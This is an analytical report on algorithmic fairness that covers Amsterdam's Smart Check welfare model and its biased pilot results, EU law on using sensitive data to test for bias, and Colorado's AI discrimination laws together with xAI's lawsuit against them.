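*The Fairness Handbook* (City of Amsterdam, 2022) sets out the city's general policy for its AI systems. Its list of 20 protected attributes on which discrimination is "highly undesired or prohibited" mixes legal bans with the city's own preferences. Income is on the list, but Smart Check could hardly avoid using it, because income helps determine who is entitled to welfare.

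The handbook helps teams choose a fairness measure with a decision tree from Aequitas, an auditing toolkit developed at the University of Chicago. A team decides whether it cares more about who the model selects or about the errors the model makes, whether it trusts the labels in its data, and whether the intervention helps people or could hurt them. If it could hurt them, the tree offers three ways to compare wrongful flags, depending on whose risk the team wants to equalise. The reporters' figures for the first Smart Check model show that this choice mattered.

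| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did not warrant investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants. The last row, which corresponds to predictive parity, suggests bias against Dutch applicants, because flags on them were wrong more often. The figures imply that the two groups had different base rates. If the labels were right, 47% of the Dutch applicants in the data and 60% of the others warranted investigation.

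Amsterdam chose the second row, the "false positive share". Officials argued that an unjustified investigation harms the person investigated and that every group should bear an equal share of this burden. They rejected the last row as too concerned with the efficiency of the model's predictions. The handbook also supports the choice on practical grounds, because a team can calculate the false positive share without knowing how many problems the model missed.

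Equal false positive shares would still have left applicants who did not warrant investigation with unequal risks of being wrongly flagged. If the city had reduced the non-Dutch share to 13.7%, these applicants would have had a 34% chance of a wrongful flag if they were non-Dutch and a 26% chance if they were Dutch. The non-Dutch risk would have been higher because such applicants made up a smaller proportion of the non-Dutch group in the data.

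The handbook's question about labels also deserved more attention. If a team does not trust its labels, the tree leads away from comparing error rates, because the team cannot count wrongful flags without knowing which flags were wrong. Amsterdam compared error rates even though it admitted that its labels were subjective.

### What the city could test

The city left nationality out of the model but used it to test the results. It compared groups by gender, age and nationality, including whether a nationality was Western. European law limits the use of more sensitive data, such as ethnicity, even for testing. In the City of Amsterdam's 2024 letter to the city council, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, wrote that staff do not ask about or record welfare applicants' religion or origin.

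Nationality is an imperfect substitute for ethnicity. Someone born in Amsterdam to Surinamese parents, with only a Dutch passport, would count as Dutch. The childcare scandal had harmed many children of migrants, and a test by nationality could miss discrimination against them.

### The first model and the correction

In 2022 the city ran the first model on applications from the previous year. Staff then re-examined the flagged cases, without consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

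The city had also measured its caseworkers' errors, which few organisations do before introducing a model. Caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants. The first model was biased in the opposite direction, and overall it was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

The developers corrected for nationality by reweighting the training data, which makes some past cases count for more than others. Suppose the data contain 600 people with a Western nationality, of whom 300 (50%) were investigation-worthy, and 400 with a non-Western nationality, of whom 280 (70%) were. The overall rate is 58%. In a common version of the technique, each investigation-worthy case counts as 1.16 cases if the person has a Western nationality and 0.83 if not. For cases that were not investigation-worthy, the weights are 0.84 for Western nationalities and 1.4 for non-Western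 ones. Both groups then have a weighted rate of 58%, so the model is less likely to treat inputs associated with nationality as signs of a problem.

Amsterdam changed the weights in these directions, and the gap by nationality almost disappeared in its tests. Internal testing also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the developers had not tried to correct other gaps, and men were still more likely to be wrongly flagged.

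Lighthouse Reports found that the correction substantially widened both the gap in the share of flags that were wrong and the gap between parents and other applicants. A trade-off was likely because reweighting gave the model no new information about applicants, but the newsroom goes too far in describing such trade-offs as mathematically inevitable.

### The live pilot

The pilot began in April 2023 according to the city's documents, and in June according to Lighthouse Reports. Smart Check processed nearly 1,600 real applications, and a flag could now lead to an investigation. The gaps reappeared in the opposite direction, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch applicants. The reporters also found a higher rate of wrongful flags among applicants with children, a group the city had not examined.

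| | More often wrongly flagged, by nationality | More often wrongly flagged, by gender |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Reweighted model, in development | Almost equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women |

The model also failed at its main task. It sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, and a flagged application was hardly more likely to contain a real problem.

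The City of Amsterdam's project overview is more favourable, reporting that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the test for bias was inconclusive. The reporters' account of performance is more convincing because they published their method and detailed results. However, neither account could compare the model directly with the caseworkers' screening, because Smart Check had replaced that screening during the pilot.

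The city's caution about bias is easier to defend. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men. If the rate for women was 22% higher, it wrongly flagged about 98 women, and chance could easily produce that difference of 18. If it wrongly flagged 160 men and 195 women instead, chance is less likely to explain the same percentage gap. The pilot therefore gave the city good reason to worry but did not prove that Smart Check would always disadvantage women.

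### Why a model that passed its tests failed in use

The model was trained mainly on cases that someone had already found suspicious, so its training data included few ordinary applications. More than half of the training cases were investigation-worthy, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

This difference also made the cut-off too low. Suppose half of the training cases, but only 7% of new applications, are investigation-worthy. A training score of 0.56 corresponds to odds of 0.56/0.44, or 1.27, so the evidence in the application has multiplied the starting odds of 1 by 1.27. For a new application the starting odds are 7/93, and the same evidence gives:

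7/93 × 1.27 ≈ 0.096, or a probability of about 9%

An applicant at the cut-off would therefore have about a 9% chance of warranting investigation, although the score suggests 56%. The city would have needed a cut-off of about 0.93 to flag only people with at least a 50% chance. A simple adjustment could have reduced the number of investigations, but the model would then have missed more real problems.

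Lighthouse Reports agrees that a higher cut-off could have prevented the excess flags, but finds the reversed bias harder to explain. Reweighting had balanced one set of past cases by nationality, and that balance would not necessarily hold among new applicants. Overcorrection might explain the bias against Dutch applicants but not the bias against women, because men were still at a disadvantage when the city tested the reweighted model. The change in gender bias must have come from the new applicants, the way staff judged their cases, or chance.

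### The Participation Council's objections

Some of the people Smart Check would assess opposed it long before the pilot. The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body of benefit recipients and their representatives, first heard about the plan in the autumn of 2021. "We wanted to know, is it to my advantage or disadvantage?" recalled Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member. In March 2022, after two more meetings, the council advised the city to stop.

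Its members objected to treating age as a sign of risk, which they considered discriminatory, and to the lack of democratic control over algorithms that use residents' data. They also argued that because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, processing everyone's personal data to find them was disproportionate. They wrote that an experiment of this kind affected citizens' fundamental rights, an objection that could not be resolved by adjusting the false positive share.

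The 3% figure is plausible. If caseworkers flag 7% of people and more than half of the investigations find nothing, about 3% of applications turn out to have a problem. But the figure is an equally strong argument against caseworkers screening every application. Van der Vliet agreed that this screening was discriminatory and said the council had always thought so.

City staff treated the advice mainly as a list of defects to fix. They removed age and several other inputs and took more care to show that they used personal data responsibly, but they continued with the project. The council stopped taking part. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted the council's members would ever have agreed: "There was too much emotion in that group". He thought they feared another scandal. Many may have, but their argument about proportionality did not depend on that fear.

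Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, pointed out that even if reweighting produced equal results for migrants and for women, it would not guarantee fair treatment of migrant women, and that even smaller groups could be at a disadvantage without anyone noticing. He also wondered why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied for it.

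The city's own handbook, published two months after the council's advice, partly supports both critics. It tells teams to ask at the start whether a predictive model is the right solution, and to discuss the definition of fairness with a representative sample of the people affected. If a model's interventions are punitive, the handbook recommends considering more helpful ones.

### The decision to stop

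Elected city councillors learned of the pilot only in March 2023. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, felt that officials were informing them of a decision rather than asking them to make one. By then the city had obtained approval from its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte.

After the pilot, de Koning's team wanted about 12 more months to improve the model, although de Koning conceded that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. In early November, de Zwart advised against continuing, because the city had not shown that the model was useful enough to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. Groot Wassink stopped the project later that month, and the city council agreed in April 2024. The city estimates that Smart Check cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

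Applications went back to caseworkers, whose errors had also affected women and Dutch applicants more. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". Berkers was right that stopping the model did not make the process fair. But the pilot had not shown that the model was fairer or much better at finding problems, so the city had little reason to keep using it while addressing its caseworkers' bias.

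### Legality, the city's norm and consent

The approvals did not settle whether Smart Check was lawful, and no court appears to have ruled on it. Leaving protected characteristics out of the inputs made direct discrimination harder to claim. An applicant could still have alleged indirect discrimination, and the pilot's poor results would have made the model harder to justify as necessary and proportionate. Human review helped the city comply with the European restriction on decisions made solely by machines, but it would not have excused a discriminatory selection.

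National law also limited the city's control over the purpose of the checks. Groot Wassink explains in his letter that Dutch social security law treats every breach of an applicant's duty to provide information as fraud. Amsterdam wanted to distinguish honest mistakes from deliberate abuse and to reduce fines. Smart Check did not make that distinction, because it predicted only whether an application warranted investigation.

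The reweighted model met the city's own norm for nationality in development but not in the pilot, at least on the recorded figures. Under that norm, a disadvantage for Dutch applicants also counted as a failure, although the city had mainly been trying to protect migrants. The city's final condition was stricter than equal results in one sample, since officials wanted to be certain that the model did not cause unwanted discrimination. A pilot of 1,600 applications could hardly have provided that certainty even if the gaps had been smaller.

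The Participation Council would have rejected Smart Check even if it had been lawful and had met the norm. The council's 15 members could not speak for all the roughly 35,000 Amsterdammers on welfare, some of whom might have accepted a model that reduced unnecessary investigations. But the city did not show that they would, and it overstates the role of citizen participation by calling it crucial to the project in its overview. The council's advice changed the model's inputs, but the project ended only after the pilot went badly.

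The Amsterdam Economic Board's article *Value hierarchy* describes a 2020 lecture by van de Poel for a research lab partly run by the city. The lecture used cars that scan for parking violations as its example. Nothing suggests that the Smart Check team drew up a value hierarchy. The team could have used one to record the choice of false positive share and the reasons for it, but the council mainly objected to building the model at all.

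### After Smart Check

In the 2024 letter, Groot Wassink acknowledged that the city cannot eliminate human bias and announced a trial that would add random checks to those based on suspicion. Random checks can show how often caseworkers miss problems in each group, which records of past investigations cannot. They would also provide better training data for any future model, although Bodaar says the city will not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. By mid-2025 the city had repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in the welfare process.

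The city dissolved the Participation Council through the *Intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (City of Amsterdam, 2024). A new ordinance (City of Amsterdam, 2025) provides for another council of welfare clients and their representatives, which can advise the city's executive on its own initiative but has no veto.

Dutch organisations now also have a professional norm for such projects. TNO's *Fair profiling with algorithms?* (2026) presents a 65-page guide that the Dutch research organisation helped to write. The guide works broadly as a checklist and covers an algorithm's purpose and context as well as data, testing and accountability. Cor Veenman, a TNO scientist, points out that an unbiased algorithm "that delivers no results also fails its purpose". Smart Check would have failed by that standard even if the pilot had found no gaps between groups.

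## European rules on using sensitive data to test for bias

The legal limits on ethnicity data that Amsterdam faced when it tested Smart Check also affect employers, lenders and insurers across the EU. Equality law forbids them from putting an ethnic group at an unjustified disadvantage, but data-protection law makes it hard for them to check whether they are doing so.

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, bans processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. These include ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, trade union membership, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not among them, so an employer can usually compare men's and women's results under the GDPR's ordinary rules. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) noted that the GDPR had no specific EU-wide exception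 for detecting bias.

### The exceptions in Article 9

Several general exceptions might cover a bias test, but lawyers disagree about the scope of each. Explicit consent, which looks like the simplest, is valid only if people can refuse without being disadvantaged. Job applicants may suspect that refusing will look bad, so data protection authorities consider consent given to an employer rarely valid. The counter-argument is that applicants can refuse freely if recruiters never learn who answered.

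Another exception covers processing that an employer needs to meet its obligations under employment law. An employer could argue that it cannot obey the ban on indirect discrimination without measuring its own results. But the exception also requires a law or collective agreement that authorises the processing, and a ban on discrimination does not obviously authorise collecting data on ethnicity. The exception for statistics also needs a basis in law, and a company's check on its own software may not qualify.

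The exception for "substantial public interest" suits bias testing best, but it also depends on a law. Britain, then still in the EU, passed one in 2018 that lets organisations use data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation to monitor equality of opportunity. In a country without such a law, an employer had to rely on a contestable reading of another exception.

### The AI Act's duty and its permission

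The AI Act classes most systems used in hiring, credit, education and welfare as high-risk. Under Article 10, the provider, usually the company that developed the system, must examine its training, validation and testing data for biases likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. It must then take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce these biases. *It's complicated* (2025), a legal analysis, argues that technical measures alone will not be enough. The paper also points to Article 15(4), a separate provision on biased outputs from systems that keep learning after release and may learn from their own biased results.

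Alongside this duty, Article 10(5) of the 2024 Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to use special-category data as far as "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias, if they met six conditions.

| Condition | What it means for a CV-screening tool |
|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work | The tester first considers invented CVs and anonymous counts |
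| Technical limits on reuse, and state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation | Codes replace names in the test file |
| Strict, documented control of access | Only authorised testers bound by confidentiality can open the file |
| No other party receives the data or has access to them | An employer cannot send applicants' ethnicity to the vendor |
| Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | Next year's test needs new data |
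| Records explain why the data were strictly necessary | The tester writes down why other data would not have been enough |

*On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024) gives the example of a company that collects sensitive data to correct a bias in recruitment and later uses them for advertising. This later use would break both the AI Act and the GDPR. The condition on deletion is harder for testers to work with because it suits a one-off correction better than continuous monitoring. Once they have deleted the data, they cannot check whether the same gap has returned among the same people.

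The ban on sharing data caused a more immediate difficulty, because most employers buy their hiring tools. The vendor had permission to use sensitive data to test for bias, but the applicants were the employer's, and the employer had no such permission. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) quotes the Act's preamble, which mentions technology that brings algorithms to the data instead of copying it. A vendor could supply testing software for the employer to run and receive only the totals, much as Amsterdam's staff ran the reporters' tests. The employer would still need its own legal ground for holding the data.

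### What the Digital Omnibus changed

On November 19, 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that would extend the permission to providers and deployers (organisations that use AI systems) for all AI systems and models. It would also lower the threshold from "strictly necessary" to "necessary" (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

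The European Data Protection Board, which represents the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, objected to the lower threshold in a joint opinion on January 20, 2026. They recommended keeping the strict necessity standard, defining the scope clearly and requiring robust safeguards, according to the National Law Review.

Lawmakers restored the word "strictly" but kept the extension. Parliament adopted the amendments on June 16 and the Council endorsed them on June 29, according to CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026). The resulting law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on July 27. It deletes Article 10(5) and moves the permission, with the same six conditions, to a new Article 4a. For deployers, and for providers of systems that are not high-risk, Article 4a covers only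 biases likely to cause the kinds of harm listed in Article 10. This part of the article "does not create any obligation to conduct such bias detection".

The preamble describes bias detection as a substantial public interest and ties Article 4a to the GDPR exception for such interests. EU law therefore now provides the legal basis that many countries lacked, although the GDPR's other rules still apply. The restored word may matter less than one would expect from the argument over it, because an organisation must show anyway that other data would not work.

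The permission already applies, so that providers can prepare, but the high-risk duties do not yet. Lawmakers postponed them from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit and welfare, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. They said standards and national authorities were not ready. A system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. A vendor could therefore release a hiring tool in November 2027 and keep selling the same design for years without examining its data under Article 10. Only systems meant for public authorities have a final deadline, August 2, 2030.

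*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) criticises the earlier version of the permission for leaving its interpretation to providers, who might apply it inconsistently or too broadly, weakening data protection. The extension gives many more organisations that discretion. But it also lets banks and employers lawfully test for bias in models they were already allowed to use on thousands of people, so lawmakers were probably right to accept the risk.

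### Equality bodies and Meta

Equality bodies, the public agencies that deal with discrimination complaints, find figures on results more useful than records of good intentions. In 2025 the Dutch and French bodies both found that Facebook's delivery of job advertisements was discriminatory. The campaign group Global Witness had investigated the platform first, according to Napolitano's *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (2026). In France, advertisements for preschool teachers reached women 93% of the time and those for mechanics 6% of the time, although nobody had targeted them by sex. An outside group could establish this because Facebook tells advertisers how many men and women saw an advertisement, but it does not give them the same count by ethnicity.

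Meta, Facebook's owner, rejected the French decision. It argued that its algorithms are designed to find the people most interested in an advertisement, and compared this to a sports brand advertising in a sports magazine instead of a gardening one. On that view, the gap between men and women is an intended result of the system and needs no correction. A technical standard has to define bias before anyone can test for it, and the definition must either include or exclude gaps like this one.

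### Standards for "unwanted" bias

ISO/IEC TS 12791, an international document also published by the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in 2024, describes techniques for treating unwanted bias in machine-learning systems that classify people or predict a number. It covers every stage of a system's life, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024). Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, note that it is only a technical specification and does not address the dispute over what bias is. A hiring team can use its techniques but must decide for itself which gaps to remove.

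The draft European standard prEN 18283 is meant to support Article 10 directly. Work on it began in August 2024 in the "Engineering aspects" working group, according to DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems*. Its scope, as published in StandICT.eu's *AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems*, includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". If an employer specifies that a tool should find applicants who resemble its best current staff, and most of those staff belong to one ethnic group, the tool will favour that group. The employer could then say that this result matches its specification.

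By February 2026 the description had changed to bias "not intended" by the provider or deployer, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). This wording is hardly better, since indirect discrimination does not require intent. However, the scope also refers to the AI Act, whose Article 10 covers discrimination prohibited by EU law regardless of what a company wanted or intended.

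The draft is stricter than its scope suggests. According to Napolitano, a provider must identify the groups at risk, starting from the list in Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which includes ethnic origin. It must choose and justify a measure for each risk and, before testing, set the largest error it will tolerate. The provider records these choices in a "bias profile" in the system's technical documentation. The draft requires the provider to test the data and the system's output, but only recommends testing real-world effects on people.

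Under the draft, the provider is also expected to show that a system is acceptable, which is harder with a small sample. Suppose a provider tolerates a gap of five percentage points and tests a hiring tool on 400 majority applicants and 50 minority applicants. The tool selects 30% and 28%. With a 95% margin of error, the true gap could be anywhere from 11 points in the minority's favour to 15 points against it. The difference is not statistically significant, so the provider could stop there under the test that Colorado drafted for life insurers, but it has not shown that the gap is below five points, as it would need to under the European draft. To show that at the same selection rates, it would need about 1,750 people in each group. The more demanding standard of proof therefore requires more sensitive data, which the provider must still justify as strictly necessary.

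The draft standard on bias, prEN 18283, is behind schedule. In October 2025 the standards bodies decided to speed up their AI work so that the main standards would be ready by the end of 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a draft can skip the formal vote if its public enquiry goes well, leaving the comments for the next version. The enquiry on prEN 18283 opened only in October 2026, and the standard was still a draft in December. Another AI Act standard, on quality management, failed a first vote and drew 1,288 comments. It took about a year from the start of its enquiry to its formal listing by the EU on October 14, 2026. At that pace, the EU would list the bias standard around October 2027, about two months before providers of hiring tools have to comply.

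### Engineers and fundamental rights

Davis and Schmidt object that the AI Act hands difficult moral questions to bodies whose expertise is mainly technical. The committee arguably lacks the legitimacy to answer these questions itself, and it may never get companies, unions and consumer groups with opposed interests to agree on answers. The standard could also end up too vague to guide anyone or too rigid for the many uses of AI. The Commission has told the standards bodies to bring in experts on fundamental rights and data protection. Outsiders still find the process hard to follow, and on November 27, 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

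A provider cannot test a system against the phrase "appropriate measures", and following a listed standard gives it legal certainty. Davis and Schmidt accept much of this argument, and add that it is easier to criticise the lawmakers' choice than to find an alternative.

A committee of engineers can sensibly require providers to fix a tolerance before they see the results, so that they cannot move the threshold afterwards, but it is badly placed to decide how large a gap between ethnic groups society should accept. The draft leaves that decision to the provider, which has a commercial interest in the answer and, for most high-risk systems, also carries out the assessment. Napolitano adds that people affected by a system have no right to see the bias profile. Equality bodies can request such documents through the authorities that supervise the AI Act if their work requires it, so a rejected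 applicant's best route may be to complain to an equality body.

Compliance with the standard would also protect a company only under the AI Act, and not against a claim of indirect discrimination in court.

### An employer that has promised not to ask

Suppose a European employer states in its privacy policy that it does not collect data on ethnicity. It receives 2,000 applications a year, 1,600 from the ethnic majority and 400 from minorities. A screening tool selects 480 of the majority applicants (30%) and 80 of the minority applicants (20%). The selection-rate ratio is 0.67, but the employer does not know this.

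The employer's legal position depends on whether it bought or built the tool. Under the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an employer that buys a tool is normally a deployer, so Article 4a allows it to test for ethnic bias but does not require it to. An employer that builds its own tool is a provider and must examine its data once the high-risk duties apply. Even then, Article 4a permits the use of sensitive data but does not require it, so the employer can keep its promise if another method works.

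The least intrusive method uses invented CVs, so it doesn't involve any real person's ethnicity. The employer submits pairs that differ only in the applicant's name and checks whether the tool scores them differently. This test can show that the tool reacts to names, but not that it gives lower scores for foreign degrees or gaps in employment, which could produce the whole difference between 30% and 20%.

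Anonymous headcounts would reveal that difference. The employer asks all applicants to state their ethnicity on a form that cannot be traced to them, and later asks the selected applicants again. If everyone answers, minorities make up 20% of applicants and 14.3% of those selected, which gives the ratio of 0.67. The employer cannot link the answers to individual CVs, so it cannot tell which inputs cause the gap. Even this may require a small amendment to the policy if it rules out all data on ethnicity, not only data about identifiable people.

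A voluntary survey linked to each application would allow a fuller analysis, but the people who answer may not be typical. Suppose 32 of the 80 selected minority applicants answer but only 68 of the 320 rejected ones do, perhaps because people with strong CVs feel safer answering. The survey would show a minority selection rate of 32%, slightly above the majority's true rate, which would hide the gap. Asking before the decision and keeping the answers from recruiters reduces this problem but does not remove it.

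Organisations can estimate ethnicity from names, as American lenders do, instead of asking people. Article 9 probably still applies, because the European Court of Justice held in 2022 that data can fall under the article even if they reveal a sensitive characteristic only indirectly. Some lawyers doubt that a mere probability reveals anything. The estimates are also inaccurate. The software would miss many people of Surinamese descent with Dutch surnames, for example. If it recognises half of the minority applicants and mislabels 5% of the majority, and its mistakes are unrelated to selection, the measured ratio is 0.79 instead of 0.67.

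A trusted third party, such as a university, could collect ethnicity from applicants under a code number. The employer would send it the codes and the tool's decisions and get back only totals. Applicants may answer more freely, and the university could also compare error rates if the employer later supplied job performance data for the people it hired. However, the university would need its own exception, such as consent or research. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* noted that the original permission gave data brokers no way to collect sensitive data on others' behalf, and Article 4a still names only providers and deployers.

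| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Invented CVs | Reactions to names or other planted details | How real applicants fare |
| Anonymous headcounts | The overall selection-rate ratio | The cause, and any difference in error rates |
| Voluntary survey | Gaps, and the inputs linked to them | Gaps hidden by who chooses to answer |
| Estimates from names | Large gaps for groups with distinctive names | Groups with common names; part of the gap |
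| Trusted third party | Gaps and, with later records, some error rates | People who do not answer; very small groups |
| No test | Nothing, unless someone complains | Any gap |

The AI Act does not require deployers to test for bias, but equality law still applies to them. Zuiderveen Borgesius warns that, without testing, indirect discrimination can remain hidden from both the organisation and its victims. If an applicant brought a convincing claim, the employer would have no figures of its own to answer it with.

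The employer may use sensitive data only if other data are not enough, so it makes sense to start with invented CVs and anonymous headcounts, which leave its promise largely intact. A ratio of 0.67 would then be a documented reason to amend the policy for a limited study, provided that the employer tells applicants before they apply and does not reopen the files of people who applied under the old promise.

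## Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law

In May 2024 Colorado became the first US state to pass a general law against discrimination by AI decision systems. Like the EU's AI Act, Senate Bill 24-205 put duties on both the developers and the deployers of these systems. The legislature postponed the law, and the AI company xAI and the federal government challenged it in court. Colorado replaced it with a narrower law in May 2026, before it had taken effect.

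### What the 2024 law required

SB 24-205 covered systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, "consequential decisions" in areas such as employment, lending, housing, health care and insurance. Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination".

Developers had to tell deployers how they had evaluated a system and what they had done to reduce the risk of discrimination. They also had to publish a summary and notify the state attorney general within 90 days of learning that a system had probably discriminated. Deployers needed a risk-management policy and a yearly impact assessment, and had to notify people before using a system to make decisions about them. Anyone they refused could find out why, correct wrong data and, where technically feasible, appeal to a human. Only the attorney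 general could enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) quotes the definition of algorithmic discrimination, which covered any "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavours people because of a protected characteristic. The definition exempted the use of a system to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants in order "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

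SB 24-205 set no measure of impact and no threshold for algorithmic discrimination. Its definition used the word "unlawful", so deployers had to look to other discrimination law, which seldom sets numerical limits either. A landlord whose model accepted one group at 0.75 times the rate of another could not tell from the law whether the gap was algorithmic discrimination, or what reasonable care required if it was. The exemption for expanding an applicant pool was also unclear. It plainly covered inviting more people to apply, but it might also have covered adding people to a shortlist.

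### xAI's lawsuit

xAI, which develops the language model Grok, sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, on April 9, 2026. It attacked the duties on developers, mainly the duty of reasonable care and the disclosures to deployers, the public and the attorney general.

xAI's main argument was that the law violated the First Amendment, which it believes protects its choices of training data, fine-tuning and instructions as expression. It argued that the duty of care would force it to redesign Grok to promote the state's views on fairness, and that the disclosures would make it take sides in a dispute over what counts as bias. It also argued that the law regulated business outside Colorado, that key terms were unconstitutionally vague, and that the diversity exemption violated equal protection by allowing discrimination the state favoured.

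The complaint also describes xAI's own norms. The company wants Grok to be "maximally truth-seeking" and says its design choices reflect its "hierarchy of values". Its published instructions for Grok 4.1 tell the model to treat subjective views from the media as biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that are well substantiated.

These instructions suit controversial questions but give little guidance on scoring a tenant or job applicant, where the nearest equivalent to truth-seeking would be calibration. xAI's consumer terms prohibit "high-stakes automated decisions" about matters such as credit, employment and housing. Its enterprise terms do not expressly ban them, and xAI says business customers already use Grok to make consequential decisions.

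xAI claims that every way of meeting the duty of care would involve altering the training data, the model or its fine-tuning. Its consumer terms are evidence against this, because a developer can also reduce risk by restricting how customers use a model. It could also warn deployers about known weaknesses. Nobody knows whether such steps would have been enough to meet the duty, and this uncertainty supports xAI's vagueness argument more than its speech argument.

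xAI also objects that the law reached "raw statistical imbalances" that nobody intended. This overlooks the word "unlawful", since an imbalance that other law permits would not have met the definition. Governor Jared Polis had voiced a similar concern when signing the bill, noting that discrimination laws generally focus on intentional conduct. But Title VII had covered unintended results in hiring for decades.

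### The federal government's objection

President Trump criticised Colorado's law by name in an executive order of December 11, 2025, saying that its ban on algorithmic discrimination "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid different outcomes for protected groups. The order also created a task force to challenge state AI laws. In March 2026 the White House again asked Congress for one national approach in a legislative framework.

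On April 24 the United States joined the lawsuit on xAI's side. In its complaint, it argues that deployers who fear liability will adjust their systems to eliminate disparities, until "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance" (quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*). The CFPB made much the same argument when it removed the effects test from lending rules.

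The argument is somewhat persuasive, because a deployer has to assess the risk before any court has ruled on whether a gap in results is lawful, and a cautious deployer might remove lawful gaps. But the record of American lenders suggests that liability for unequal results does not reliably eliminate them.

Colorado has not yet answered in court because a judge suspended the deadlines. *DOJ Joins Musk's xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (Mekelburg, 2026) reports that Weiser's office declined to comment when the federal government intervened. In August 2025, Weiser had called the law "really problematic", but he also promised to challenge the executive order if the federal government withheld money from Colorado because of the law. Consumer and civil rights advocates had already answered the federal argument in the lending dispute by pointing out that a model can discriminate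 without anyone intending it.

### Accurate predictions and fair decisions

The claim that non-discrimination requires false results confuses a prediction with the decision based on it. Suppose a model estimates the chance that a prospective tenant will pay the rent on time for a year. A landlord receives 100 applications from each of two groups, and the estimates are accurate for both.

| Chance of paying on time | Group A | Group B |
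|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 people | 30 people |
| 80% | 30 people | 50 people |
| 50% | 10 people | 20 people |

With a cut-off of 85%, the landlord accepts 60 people from A and 30 from B, for a selection-rate ratio of 0.5. If the landlord has enough flats and lowers the cut-off to 75% for everyone, the numbers rise to 90 and 80, and the ratio to 0.89. The model's estimates are unchanged and still accurate, but the expected share of late payers rises from 10% to about 15%.

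A developer could instead narrow the gap by falsifying the estimates. The average is 83% in A and 77% in B, so adding six points to every score in B would make the averages equal. Fifty people whose real chance is 80% would then score 86%, and a landlord with a cut-off of 85% would accept them on a false estimate. This is the distortion that the executive order describes. It would probably also be disparate treatment, because it changes scores according to group.

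SB 24-205 did not require anyone to falsify scores, but it placed a duty of care on developers as well as deployers. Developers control the estimates but usually not the cut-off, so the federal objection is stronger against their duty than against the deployers'.

Separating the two steps does not remove every conflict. If the landlord has only 90 flats, choosing at random among the 170 people above the lower cut-off would mean about 13 late payers instead of nine. The landlord would have to weigh lost rent against a smaller gap, with accurate estimates of both.

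An accurate model can also reproduce prejudice if, as at the French telecommunications company, accuracy means matching the staff's own choices.

### The 2026 replacement

Polis signed *Senate Bill 26-189* on May 14, 2026, and it applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027. The new law covers a system if its output "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning that the output is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome. It excludes tools that only summarise or organise information for human review. This exclusion addresses one of xAI's objections, which was that the old law could have covered a spreadsheet listing job applicants.

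| | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Reasonable care by developers and deployers | No separate duty; existing discrimination law applies |
| Deployer's risk policy and impact assessments | Required | Not required |
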